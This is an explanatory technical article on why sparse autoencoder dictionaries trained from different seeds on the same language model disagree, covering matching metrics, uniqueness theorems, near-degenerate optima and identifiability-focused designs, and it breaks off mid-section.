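# When sparse dictionaries from different training runs disagree but still reflect real structure

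## How is agreement between two sparse dictionaries measured?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can inspect. It learns a dictionary, which is a long list of directions, and represents each internal state of the model as a sum of a few of them. Researchers label the directions ("adverbs of frequency", "percent signs"), switch them off to see what changes, and use them to explain how the model works. This work assumes that the dictionary reflects the model rather than the accidents of one training run. Yet two SAEs trained on the same model with the same data and settings, but different random starting weights, often learn dictionaries that match poorly. The measured agreement depends on what counts as a match, and published figures use several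 different definitions.

### From activations to a dictionary

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called the activation vector, for every token (a word or a piece of one). In Pythia 160M, a small open model common in this research, this vector has 768 entries, or neurons. Single neurons tend to respond in several unrelated contexts instead of standing for one concept, a problem researchers call polysemanticity.

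The usual explanation is that the model stores concepts as directions and packs in more directions than it has dimensions. Only 768 directions in a 768-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular to one another. Vastly more can be nearly perpendicular: two random directions there typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. If only a few concepts are present on any one token, the small overlaps do little harm, and the model has room for many thousands of features. (A feature, here, is a property that the model represents, whether or not any tool has found it.)

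An SAE is an attempt to unpack them. In the form that Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give, with lightly changed symbols, it first encodes an activation vector $x$ and then decodes the result:

$$z=\sigma(W_{enc}\,x+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{dec}\,z+b_{dec}$$

The vector $z$ is the code. It has one entry per latent, the SAE's basic unit, and nearly all entries are zero. Each latent has a row in $W_{enc}$, which (with a bias) determines when it is active and how strongly, and a column in $W_{dec}$, its decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when active. The columns of $W_{dec}$ together are the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these weights at once to minimise

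$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\alpha\,R(z)$$

where $R$ is a penalty on codes that are not sparse and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

The main SAE variants differ in how they keep the code sparse. The older design uses a ReLU for $\sigma$, which sets negative values to zero, and an L1 penalty, where $R$ is the sum of the activations. The penalty grows with the strength of each active latent, so it also makes the surviving activations too small. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each input. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets anything below it to zero.

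### Pairing the latents

Suppose two runs have finished. Comparing latent 1 of run A with latent 1 of run B is pointless, because the numbering is arbitrary: shuffle the rows of the encoder, shuffle the columns of the decoder the same way, and the SAE computes exactly what it did before. (Latents could also trade a longer decoder direction for weaker activations, but standard training holds every decoder direction at length one.) So any comparison has to begin by finding out which latent goes with which. The raw material is a table of cosines between decoder directions. Here is an invented one for two dictionaries of three latents each:

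| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Nearest-neighbour matching takes the highest entry in each row. A1 is matched to B1 (0.95), A2 also to B1 (0.80), and A3 to B3 (0.40). The average is 0.72, and two of the three latents in A have a counterpart at 0.7 or higher. But this matches B1 twice and leaves B2 unmatched. Matching from B to A instead takes the highest entry in each column, which gives 0.95, 0.55 and 0.40. The average falls to 0.63, and only one of the three latents in B has a counterpart at 0.7 or higher.

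One-to-one matching gives each latent a single partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. With three latents there are six possible pairings. The best is A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3, with a total of 1.90. Swapping the partners of A1 and A2 lowers the total to 1.40. The average cosine is again 0.63, with one pair in three above 0.7. Real dictionaries have too many possible pairings to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a time that grows with the cube of the number of latents. Even so, EleutherAI, the research group behind one of the main studies, reports that matching 131,000 latents took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory.

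The choice between the two procedures matters less in practice than in the toy table. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two procedures select nearly the same matched latents, with an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical sets. Some papers use rules in between. For instance, *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, a 2026 study of pruned language models, counts a pair only if each latent is the other's nearest neighbour. In the table above, that rule would leave A1–B1 as the only match over 0.7.

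EleutherAI chose the 0.7 threshold because it excluded over 99% of the cases in which matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave different partners. The threshold is also far above chance. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, which preserves its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no match reached 0.7. In the unrotated dictionaries, latents matched at this level were active on largely the same tokens (a median correlation of 0.90 at two of the three sparsity settings), while second-best matches were not (0.03 or less).

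A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so two unit vectors with that cosine share only about half of their squared length. Latents matched at 0.7 are recognisably similar but may not be interchangeable. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched latents could substitute for each other in image models. Li removed one latent's contribution from a layer, separately removed the contribution of its partner from another run, and compared the effects on the model's output. The effects agreed within a preset tolerance for 12% to 70% of all matched pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. The rule Li fitted to predict this agreement from the latents' directions alone required a decoder cosine of 0.96 and an encoder cosine of 0.71.

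Once the latents have partners, there are two common ways to boil the result down to a number. One is the share of latents whose match clears the threshold. The other is the mean matched cosine, the average over all pairs in the best one-to-one matching, good and bad alike:

$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\cos(a_i,\,b_{\pi(i)})\bigr|$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the decoder directions of the two runs and $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed it as a standard score under the name PW-MCC. (The abbreviation is a trap: elsewhere "MCC" means the correlation between two runs' activations, which is a different thing.) With many runs one can also score latents singly. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs and computed, for each latent of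 one run, the fraction of the other 95 that contain a match at 0.7. This estimates its reappearance probability.

### The 42% result

Paulo and Belrose (2025) made run-to-run disagreement a prominent worry with *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth feedforward block of Pythia 160M, using 8 billion tokens from the model's own training data. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. To compare two runs, they applied the Hungarian algorithm once to the encoder weights and once to the decoder directions. Under their strict definition, a latent was shared only if both matchings paired it with the same latent in the other run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. They called the remaining latents orphans.

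Two runs shared 42% of their latents by that test. (EleutherAI's blog post on the work gives 53% for what appears to be the same setup, and neither text explains the difference.) The share was 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model.

The cosines formed two peaks, one of close counterparts and one of pairs with little in common, which were matched only because the algorithm had to give every latent a partner. The average cosine was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 where they disagreed. Few pairs fell between the peaks, so moderate changes in the cut-off usually have little effect on the share of pairs above it, which makes that share a meaningful statistic. The two peaks also show that some latents recur almost exactly while others do not recur, rather than every direction changing slightly from run to run. A fair number of the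 latents that do not recur are still perfectly interpretable.

Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries in all, and about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If each latent had an independent 42% chance of a match in each of the other dictionaries, only about 1% would have gone unmatched in all eight. So whether a latent reappears depends largely on the latent itself. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same split in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model: many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

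When Paulo and Belrose varied the training settings, they found that agreement fell with wider dictionaries and larger $k$, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. In the conference version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose (2026) suggest that the abrupt cut-off in TopK makes an already bumpy loss surface worse, leaving more places for training to settle. Because width affects agreement and the Llama dictionary was also four times as wide, the drop from 42% to 30% should not be read as an effect of model size.

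Lim and colleagues reproduced two of these effects on the smaller Pythia 70M, with three runs at each setting, counting a latent as stable if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion training tokens, the stable share was 64% at $k=64$, 56% at $k=128$ and 3% at $k=256$. The drop at $k=256$ is partly due to dead latents. Only about a fifth of the dictionary was active often enough to count, though even among those latents only 16% were stable. The model has 512 dimensions, so 256 active latents is hardly sparse. At the two smaller values of $k$, stability rose steeply during training, so an SAE stopped early can look much less reproducible than the same SAE trained to the end.

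### How 42% and 0.80 can both be true

Song and colleagues are much more optimistic, arguing that high consistency is attainable with the right design. They report a mean matched cosine of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language models. Part of the apparent contradiction with the 42% figure comes from how the two numbers are calculated.

Two sets of matched pairs can have the same mean cosine but different shares above a threshold. If 42 of a hundred pairs have a cosine of 0.99 and the other 58 have a cosine of 0.67, the mean is 0.80 and the share above 0.7 is 42%. If all hundred have a cosine of 0.80, the mean is the same but the share is 100%. When a fraction $s$ of pairs reaches a threshold $t$, the mean can lie anywhere from $s\,t$ to $s+(1-s)\,t$, which is 0.29 to 0.83 for 42% and 0.7. If the mean is 0.80, the share of pairs that reach 0.7 could be as low as a third.

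The real distributions are less extreme than these, and they show that the two studies differ in their results as well as their scoring. In one comparison of two runs, Song and colleagues found that 13,640 of 16,383 matched pairs, or 83%, had a cosine above 0.58. Since the mean was about 0.8, the share above 0.7 must be between roughly half and 83%. Paulo and Belrose's two averages are 0.72 and 0.33, so their overall mean is below 0.72 (these averages include encoder cosines, so the decoder figure could be a little higher). By either score, Song and colleagues' runs probably agreed more.

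Several differences in method could explain their higher agreement. Their Pythia 160M dictionary was half as wide, it came from a different part of the model, and they did not require the encoders to match. They also tried several sparsity levels and reported the one with the highest agreement. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same work, reports that the best $k$ on Pythia was 20, the smallest value they tried. On Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, the best was 80, although they had also tried 20 and 40, so a smaller $k$ does not always help. Paulo and Belrose's 42% is the result for one setting, while 0.80 is closer to the best that a search could find.

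The main figures for TopK SAEs, with what each one counts:

| Study | Model | Latents | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Share matched at 0.7 by encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Same | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M | 16,384 | Mean matched cosine | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 65,536 | Mean matched cosine | 0.79 |
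| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, $k=64$ | 8,192 | Share matched at 0.7 in both other runs | 64% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, $k=64$ | 16,384 | Mean reappearance probability | about 0.75 |

Studies also disagree about which activation function gives more stable dictionaries, and differences in how they calculate the scores don't explain why. Paulo and Belrose found L1 dictionaries more stable than TopK. Song and colleagues found the reverse, with scores of 0.82 for TopK and 0.47 for the standard L1 design on Pythia, and 0.79 and 0.57 on Gemma. The Pythia gap may be somewhat inflated, since the best L1 result came at the strongest penalty they tried and a stronger one might have done better. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes the conflict and relays a suggestion that differing numbers of dead latents explain part of it. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues,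 2026) compared the designs at equal width and similar sparsity on two vision and two language models and found almost no difference, with an average matched cosine of 0.74 for ReLU and 0.73 for TopK. Which design looks more stable therefore seems to depend on the other settings, and there is no good basis yet for calling either one more stable.

### What a high score can establish

Two dictionaries can score as similar for reasons other than shared features. They may have had the same starting point. Brzozowski and Chung examined archetypal SAEs, which build their directions from cluster centres in the activation data, and found that the runs behind the method's reported stability had all begun from the same centres, so the distance between the dictionaries was zero before training started. An offset in the data can also raise the score. Activation vectors often sit far from the origin,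 so directions built from them are similar to one another. For Pythia 160M, the average cosine between cluster centres was 0.36, and it fell to 0.002 once Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean. Duplicates within a dictionary can raise the score too. In one of Choi and colleagues' test versions, which had many near-copies within each dictionary, removing them lowered the mean matched cosine from 0.85 to 0.78.

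Saying that two runs agree is different from saying that the dictionary is identifiable or that its features are real. Agreement is an observation about particular dictionaries, and the scores above measure it. A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the training objective together fix its directions, up to order and scale, wherever training starts. Theorems guarantee this under strict conditions, but on a real model agreement between runs is only evidence for it, and weak evidence if the runs were never free to differ. The features are real if the model represents these properties, and two runs can agree on something false because they share a method and its biases. Song and colleagues themselves warn that a highly consistent dictionary can still support unfaithful explanations.

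In tests on synthetic data, where the experimenter knows the true features, dictionaries that agree more across runs also tend to recover those features better. Across Choi and colleagues' synthetic tests, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with how well the dictionaries recovered the true directions. But a lower agreement score doesn't always mean the dictionaries missed the true features. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents, twice as many as needed. The dictionaries scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against each other, because the extra latents allowed several good ways to cover the same feature and different runs settled on different ones.

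## When should two training runs agree?

Disagreement between runs indicates a problem only if the data and the training objective should have forced the runs to agree. Sparse coding, an older field that studies how to write signals as sums of a few dictionary directions, has theorems about when agreement is forced. Hillar and Sommer's *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves the main one, which gives conditions under which any sparse method that reconstructs the data must recover the original dictionary and codes, apart from trivial changes such as reordering. Song and colleagues adapted this theorem to TopK SAEs.

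### The uniqueness theorem

Take a dictionary $A$ of $d$ directions in an $m$-dimensional space, and codes with at most $k$ active latents ("$k$-sparse" codes). The theorem requires $A$ to satisfy the spark condition: two different $k$-sparse codes never produce the same vector. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent group of directions, meaning a group in which some weighted sum, with weights that are not all zero, comes to zero. The condition holds exactly when

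$$\text{spark}(A) > 2k$$

The $2k$ comes from subtracting one code from another. If two different codes produced the same vector, their difference would give a weighted sum of at most $2k$ directions that equals zero, so those directions would be linearly dependent. For example, the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ in a plane have spark 3, because no two of them are dependent but all three together are. The condition holds for $k=1$ but fails for $k=2$, where the vector $(1,1)$ can be written either as one unit each of the first two directions or as $\sqrt2$ units of the third.

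The theorem then says that there is a set of $n=k\binom{d}{k}^2$ codes, all $k$-sparse, with the following property. If two dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ both satisfy the spark condition, and both reproduce the data from those codes exactly, using $k$-sparse codes of their own, then

$$A'=APD$$

where $P$ reorders the directions and $D$ rescales them (and may flip their signs). The two dictionaries are the same in every way that matters.

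Each requirement removes one source of ambiguity. If codes could be dense, any $m$ independent directions would reconstruct everything, and the data would give no reason to prefer one set over another. If reconstruction could be inexact, slightly tilted dictionaries would do about as well as the true one. If two features always appeared together in the same proportion, the data would determine only their sum, so the codes must cover enough combinations and strengths to distinguish every direction. The spark condition rules out the remaining case, in which the directions allow two sparse codes for the same vector.

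Training sets of real activations fall far short of the theorem's data requirement. For Song and colleagues' Pythia 160M dictionary, with 16,384 latents and $k=20$, $n$ is about $10^{133}$ codes, but they trained on 500 million tokens. Under the theorem, $n$ codes are sufficient, but fewer may be enough. In their smallest synthetic test, with 16 features and $k=3$, the formula gives 940,800 codes, yet TopK SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly from 50,000 samples.

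The zero-error condition also fails, because every SAE on a real model leaves part of the activation unexplained. Exact sparsity holds for the SAE's own codes, because TopK imposes it, but the model itself may use more than $k$ features on some tokens. For the spark condition, any $m+1$ vectors in $m$ dimensions are dependent, so the spark can be at most $m+1$. With $k=20$ and 768 dimensions, this limit is far above what the condition requires. With $k=256$ in the 512 dimensions of Pythia 70M, the setting in which Lim and colleagues found only 3% of latents stable, the condition holds only if the spark reaches its maximum. Even when the limit is high enough, the condition may not hold, and nobody can check it directly for a large dictionary because, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out, computing the spark is NP-hard.

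Song and colleagues propose checking the spark condition indirectly, by decoding a code into a vector, encoding that vector, and seeing whether the same code comes back. If this round trip works for every $k$-sparse code, the spark condition holds, because an encoder cannot map one vector to two different codes.

A standard SAE can't pass the exact version of this test. Its encoder computes each activation as a weighted sum of the input's entries, plus a constant. For latent $i$ to get the right value whether or not latent $j$ is also active, row $i$ of the encoder has to be perpendicular to decoder direction $j$. If this holds for every pair, the decoder directions must be linearly independent, so there can be at most $m$ of them, and SAEs usually have many times more. A standard SAE can therefore only come close to meeting the theorem's conditions. Song and colleagues argued in their preprint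 that TopK training directly optimises for these conditions, but they dropped that claim from the published version, which offers no formal guarantee for real activations.

Other theorems require different conditions that are no easier to meet. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the solution is unique when features are so rare that almost every input contains just one, no two feature directions have a positive dot product, and the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) relies on sparse, nearly perpendicular features and warns that isolating single features becomes much harder, or impossible, when its conditions fail.

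### Solutions that are almost tied

When these guarantees don't hold, the outcome depends on the shape of the training loss. The SAE loss isn't convex. If it were, averaging two equally good solutions would never increase the loss, and training would reach the same lowest region from any starting weights. For example, a perfect SAE with two latents and a copy with the latents swapped both have zero loss. Halfway between them, the two latents are identical and point between the original directions, so they can't reconstruct either feature properly. The loss is therefore higher between the two solutions, and the starting weights determine which one a run reaches.

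That tie is harmless because matching undoes the swap. Ties matter when the dictionaries really differ. Near-degenerate optima are different solutions with almost the same training loss, so the seed determines which one training reaches.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses the loss landscape using an approximation for very sparse data, in which features appear one at a time. If which features activate which latents is fixed, the loss is convex in the decoder with the encoder frozen, and convex in the encoder with the decoder frozen, but not convex in both together. Each activation pattern has its own region of the landscape, and training can settle in a poor one. In the paper's example, there are two perpendicular features and two latents. One latent responds to both features and has decoder column $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$,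 while the other is dead. Within that activation pattern, changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the loss below 1, although a loss of 0 is possible. A run that ends there has failed, rather than found one of several equally good solutions, and a better optimiser would help.

Better optimisation doesn't make runs agree when different solutions have equally low loss. Tang and colleagues show that once there are more latents than features, many solutions have zero loss, and some of them recover none of the features. For example, let the true features be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, present in any non-negative amounts, and give a TopK SAE three latents with $k=2$. Run A learns the two true directions and leaves the third latent unused. Run B learns $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$. For the input $(3,1)$, run A uses activations of 3 and 1, while run B uses 2.83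 of its first latent and 1.41 of its second, and both reconstruct the input exactly. Run B can reconstruct every possible input with at most two latents, so its TopK reconstruction loss is zero, the same as run A's, although all its directions are at least 45 degrees from either feature. An L1 penalty would favour run A, whose activations for this input add up to 4, compared with 4.24 for run B. The spark condition excludes run B's dictionary because two of its directions are opposites and so linearly dependent.

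### Too many latents, or too few

Song and colleagues tested how agreement depends on the number of latents, using synthetic data with a known dictionary. They generated each data point by picking $k$ true features at random, giving them random strengths and adding them up. They then trained five SAEs from different seeds on the same data.

In the matched case, with 16 latents for 16 features in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs reached a mean matched cosine of 0.97 with the true dictionary, and the runs agreed with one another about as closely. The standard L1 design scored only 0.63, little better than chance. Random directions in eight dimensions are often fairly close together, and a rough calculation gives about 0.6 for two unrelated dictionaries of this size.

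In the surplus case, the earlier example of 160 latents for 80 features, the scores were 0.95 against the truth and 0.77 between runs. Part of this gap arises because the two scores cover different numbers of latents. The comparison with the truth can use only 80 pairs, one for each true feature, so it includes only the 80 best-fitting latents. The comparison between runs averages over all 160 pairs.

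How much can the spare latents explain? Suppose that the 80 best latents in each run have a cosine of 0.95 with their true features, and that the small errors in the two runs are unrelated. Two latents for the same feature then have a cosine of about $0.95^2=0.90$ with each other. For the average over all 160 pairs to come out at 0.77, the spare pairs must average 0.64:

$$\frac{80\times0.90+80\times0.64}{160}=0.77$$

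About 0.05 of the total gap of 0.18 therefore comes from comparing two imperfect copies with each other instead of with the original, and the spare latents can account for the remaining 0.13. Song and colleagues don't report the two halves separately, so this is a consistency check and not a measurement. The spare pairs would average 0.54 if the errors in the two runs coincided exactly, and 0.74 if they pointed in opposite directions.

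Spare latents can differ this much between runs without being wrong. Imagine two dictionaries in which every latent exactly copies a true feature. Each feature has one copy, and the 80 spare latents duplicate features at random. One run might have three copies of a feature that the other has only once. On average, about 118 of the 160 latents would pair with an exact match, and the other 42 would have to pair with latents for different features. The score would be 0.74, plus whatever those 42 mismatched pairs contribute. Song and colleagues found near-duplicates of this kind. When they ranked the latents by similarity to the true features, the similarity stayed high well past the 80th latent. They call the result selection ambiguity.

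In the shortage case, with 80 latents for 800 features, the scores fell to 0.75 against the truth and 0.60 between runs. A nearly identical experiment in 20 dimensions gave 0.74 and 0.62, but random directions would score roughly 0.65 and 0.5 there. With ten times as many features as latents, each latent will resemble some feature by chance, so these SAEs recovered much less of the truth than one would expect from a score of 0.75.

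With more latents than concepts, runs agree poorly despite recovering the concepts well, whereas with too few latents, low agreement reflects poor recovery. Agreement between runs alone can't show which case applies to a language model, because its true dictionary is unknown. Both can even occur in the same dictionary, since common concepts take up more latents than rare ones.

Song and colleagues also varied $k$, using 40 latents for data with 40 features, eight of them active at a time. Recovery was best at $k=8$ and fell faster when $k$ was too small than when it was too large, so they suggest erring slightly high. The result may be useful in practice, but it isn't evidence for the uniqueness theorem, which needs a spark above 16. The data had only eight dimensions, so the spark could not exceed 9. At $k=8$, any eight independent directions could reconstruct every data point if the encoder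 were free to choose the activations. Something else, perhaps the limits of the linear encoder, must have favoured the true dictionary.

### The same dictionary can give different codes

So far "agreement" has meant agreement between dictionaries. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that the codes should agree as well, because researchers interpret a model by looking at which latents are active on a given input. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent trainings on unlimited data would satisfy both

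$$\lVert z(x)-\Pi z'(x)\rVert\le\epsilon_z \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert D-D'\Pi^{T}\rVert\le\epsilon_D$$

for almost every input $x$. Here $z$ and $z'$ are the codes, $D$ and $D'$ are the dictionaries, and $\Pi$ reorders latents and may flip their signs. The same $\Pi$ has to work for every input, and the definition has force only if both error terms are small. It makes no mention of true features, so researchers can test it on a real model.

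The second inequality doesn't imply the first. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder can be matched by another that reconstructs equally well but uses different latents on some inputs. Their construction puts two pairs of directions in one plane. One pair is $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The other is $(1,\kappa)$ and $(\kappa,1)$, scaled to length one, for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. With $\kappa=0.5$, the vector $(1,1)$ is one unit of each direction in the first pair, or about 0.75 units of each in the second. Both codes have two active latents, with none in common. Two runs could learn this dictionary perfectly and still describe the same token differently. Sparse-coding researchers already knew that such dictionaries exist, and the proof doesn't show how often training produces one.

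To rule them out, Nelson and colleagues need something stronger than the spark condition. Spark forbids exact dependence among directions, but when reconstruction is imperfect, near-dependence does almost as much harm. The classical remedy is the restricted isometry property, which requires

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\le\lVert Dz\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse $z$. In words, decoding roughly preserves length, so any small group of directions must be close to perpendicular. Checking every group is hopeless. Their approximate version checks only the groups that occur: take the latents active on one input together with those active on another, and require the inequality for combinations of that set.

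If this holds with $\delta<1$, the reconstruction error is small enough, and the data are varied enough, then the dictionaries and codes of two runs must nearly match. The data are varied enough if every latent appears in some pair of inputs that share no other latent, and the activations within each group vary in $k$ independent ways. When Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, they found their original version of this last assumption too weak and replaced it. Lean has checked the core of the corrected proof, but not the step that derives its starting conditions from the new assumption.

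"Small enough" turns out to be very small. Their bound on the error depends on $\delta$, on $k$ and on how varied the codes are. They scale inputs to length one, and in the most favourable case their formula then allows an error of at most

$$\frac{1}{24\sqrt{k}}$$

which is about 0.7% of the input's length for $k=40$. Their best SAE on Pythia 160M has a mean squared error of 0.148, a typical error of about 38% of the length. The theorem is nowhere near applying to it.

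### Near-perfect agreement that does not carry over

Nelson and colleagues compared four designs, each with 4,096 latents and $k=40$. The first is an ordinary TopK SAE. AbsTopK keeps the 40 activations with the largest absolute value, including negative ones. iSAE adds a training penalty for groups of directions that are far from perpendicular. iSAE-ME also replaces the one-step encoder with an encoder that revises its code five times, so one latent's activation can correct for the others.

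They trained all four on synthetic data with 4,096 random feature directions in 768 dimensions, and on activations from Pythia 160M. The table gives the squared reconstruction error, the mean matched cosine between dictionaries, and the code overlap. For a given input, code overlap is the number of matched latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| Design | Synthetic: error | Cosine | Code overlap | Pythia: error | Cosine | Code overlap |
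|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On synthetic data, the changes raise agreement from poor to almost perfect. The first big gain, from replacing TopK with AbsTopK, is partly a capacity effect. The synthetic features can take negative values and TopK latents can't, so a TopK SAE would need 8,192 latents to cover the 4,096 features, but it had only 4,096.

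The second gain comes from the encoder. AbsTopK dictionaries already matched at 0.935, but their codes overlapped by only 0.487. Nelson and colleagues discarded the encoders and computed new codes from the same dictionaries with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that adds one direction at a time, choosing each to fit what the previous ones left unexplained. The overlap rose to 0.914, so the dictionaries were already good enough. The one-step encoder could not find the right codes, as one would expect from its trouble with the round trip, but the five-step encoder could.

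On Pythia, AbsTopK again raises agreement, but the five-step encoder now has the lowest agreement of the four, slightly below plain TopK, even though it also has the lowest error. Its code overlap of 0.375 means that two runs share roughly 22 of the 40 latents active on a typical token. The same happens on DINOv2, an image model, where iSAE-ME has the lowest error (0.191) and the lowest code overlap (0.356, against 0.519 for TopK).

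The penalty worked as intended on Pythia, cutting the average departure from perpendicularity, on Nelson and colleagues' scale, from 0.183 to 0.114. Eighty random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.103, so there was little room to reduce it further. Yet the dictionaries matched slightly less well than before, and the codes overlapped less. Making the directions nearly perpendicular is evidently not enough to produce agreement on real activations.

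### Is optimisation the remaining barrier?

Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle for iSAE-ME. The five-step encoder reconstructs Pythia's activations best, so it can express good codes, and they infer that training is failing to find the solution that all runs would agree on. They add that the SAEs may also be too small to represent the data.

One of their own experiments shows that optimisation can be a barrier. In a second synthetic data set, the true directions came in clusters, which makes them harder to tell apart. iSAE-ME ended with an error of 0.040 and a matched cosine of 0.932. The data contained no noise, so the true dictionary with the true codes would have had zero error. Either training stopped short of the best solution, or five encoding steps weren't enough to compute the true codes.

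The Pythia result doesn't support the same inference, because nobody knows the lowest error that 4,096 latents could reach on Pythia. Near-degenerate optima would also produce low error together with low agreement. A more flexible encoder can make more dictionaries work well, and different runs may then converge to different ones.

Real activations probably break the theorem's assumptions. The error is more than fifty times what the theorem allows in its most favourable case, so even perfect optimisation would not guarantee agreement unless it also removed nearly all of that error. The bound is probably loose, since the best synthetic runs also exceeded it and still agreed. The variety assumption is also doubtful. Nelson and colleagues regard it as pathological for an SAE to use $k$ latents on a part of the data that varies in fewer than $k$ ways, but a TopK SAE with $k=40$ has to use 40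 latents on every token, however simple the token is. If a concept lies on a curve, or some features nearly always occur together, the data may not determine the choice of latents.

The matching-pursuit test is also evidence against blaming the encoder's training for the instability. On Pythia, codes from matching pursuit agreed less between runs than the SAEs' own codes did, for all four designs. The algorithm involves no training, so the instability must come from the dictionaries, how they fit the data, or the algorithm's own greedy choices. Nelson and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that training on real activations is more complicated, but it is equally consistent with several sparse codes describing the data with similar accuracy.

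Too few latents could explain some of the disagreement, as in the runs where Song and colleagues' dictionaries had a shortage of them. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries with more latents agreed less.

Comparing the final losses of many individual runs would help separate the two explanations. If the runs with the lowest loss agree with each other and the rest do not, optimisation is the problem, and better training should fix it. If runs with different dictionaries tie at the lowest loss anyone can find, the objective itself does not determine which dictionary a run learns. Nelson and colleagues report only one error figure per design, which is not enough to distinguish these cases. Optimisation is a plausible part of the explanation for Pythia, but there is no good reason yet to call it the main one.

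## Why are the directions of co-occurring features hard to pin down?

Features that nearly always occur together are the simplest case in which real activations may not determine the latents. The strengths of two such features usually vary from input to input, so the activations spread over part of a plane. The data then determine the plane but may leave open which two directions inside it the SAE should use. The calculations below use plane geometry to derive how far those directions can vary and what fixes them, for an idealised pair of features rather than from measurements on a model.

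### Many pairs of directions fit equally well

Let the true directions of two features be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, at 0 and 90 degrees, and suppose that neither ever appears without the other. Whenever the pair is present, the activation is $x=(s_1,s_2)$, with both strengths positive. An SAE with decoder directions $u$ and $v$ has to write it as

$$x=a\,u+b\,v,\qquad a,b\ge0$$

because latents in the usual designs can't have negative activations. The points it can reach form a cone, the wedge between $u$ and $v$. Any pair whose cone encloses all the data reconstructs it exactly, and an ordinary encoder can compute $a$ and $b$, which are linear functions of $x$. Typical points need both latents whichever pair the SAE has learned. The number of active latents (L0) is therefore the same for all these pairs, and a TopK SAE with $k=2$ has zero loss with any of them.

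Suppose the strengths range from 1 to 2. The data lie between 26.6 degrees (the direction of $(2,1)$) and 63.4 degrees (the direction of $(1,2)$). Run A might learn directions at 20 and 70 degrees, while run B learns directions at −30 and 120 degrees. Both runs reconstruct every point perfectly with two latents. Yet each direction in A is 50 degrees from its closest match in B, a cosine of 0.64, so neither of A's latents would count as shared at the usual threshold of 0.7.

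Comparing activations instead of directions would hide this disagreement. If the two strengths are independent and uniform between 1 and 2, the activations of matched latents have a cosine of 0.97 across inputs, and those of mismatched latents still have a cosine of 0.95. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two latents can even have exactly proportional activations and perpendicular decoder directions. The latents in runs A and B do span the same plane, which is why Gerasimov and colleagues also compare the subspaces that groups of latents span.

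### An L1 penalty favours the narrowest cone

Under an L1 penalty the pairs no longer tie, because the penalty depends on $a+b$ and not on how many latents are active. For two directions at an angle $\theta$ on either side of the diagonal,

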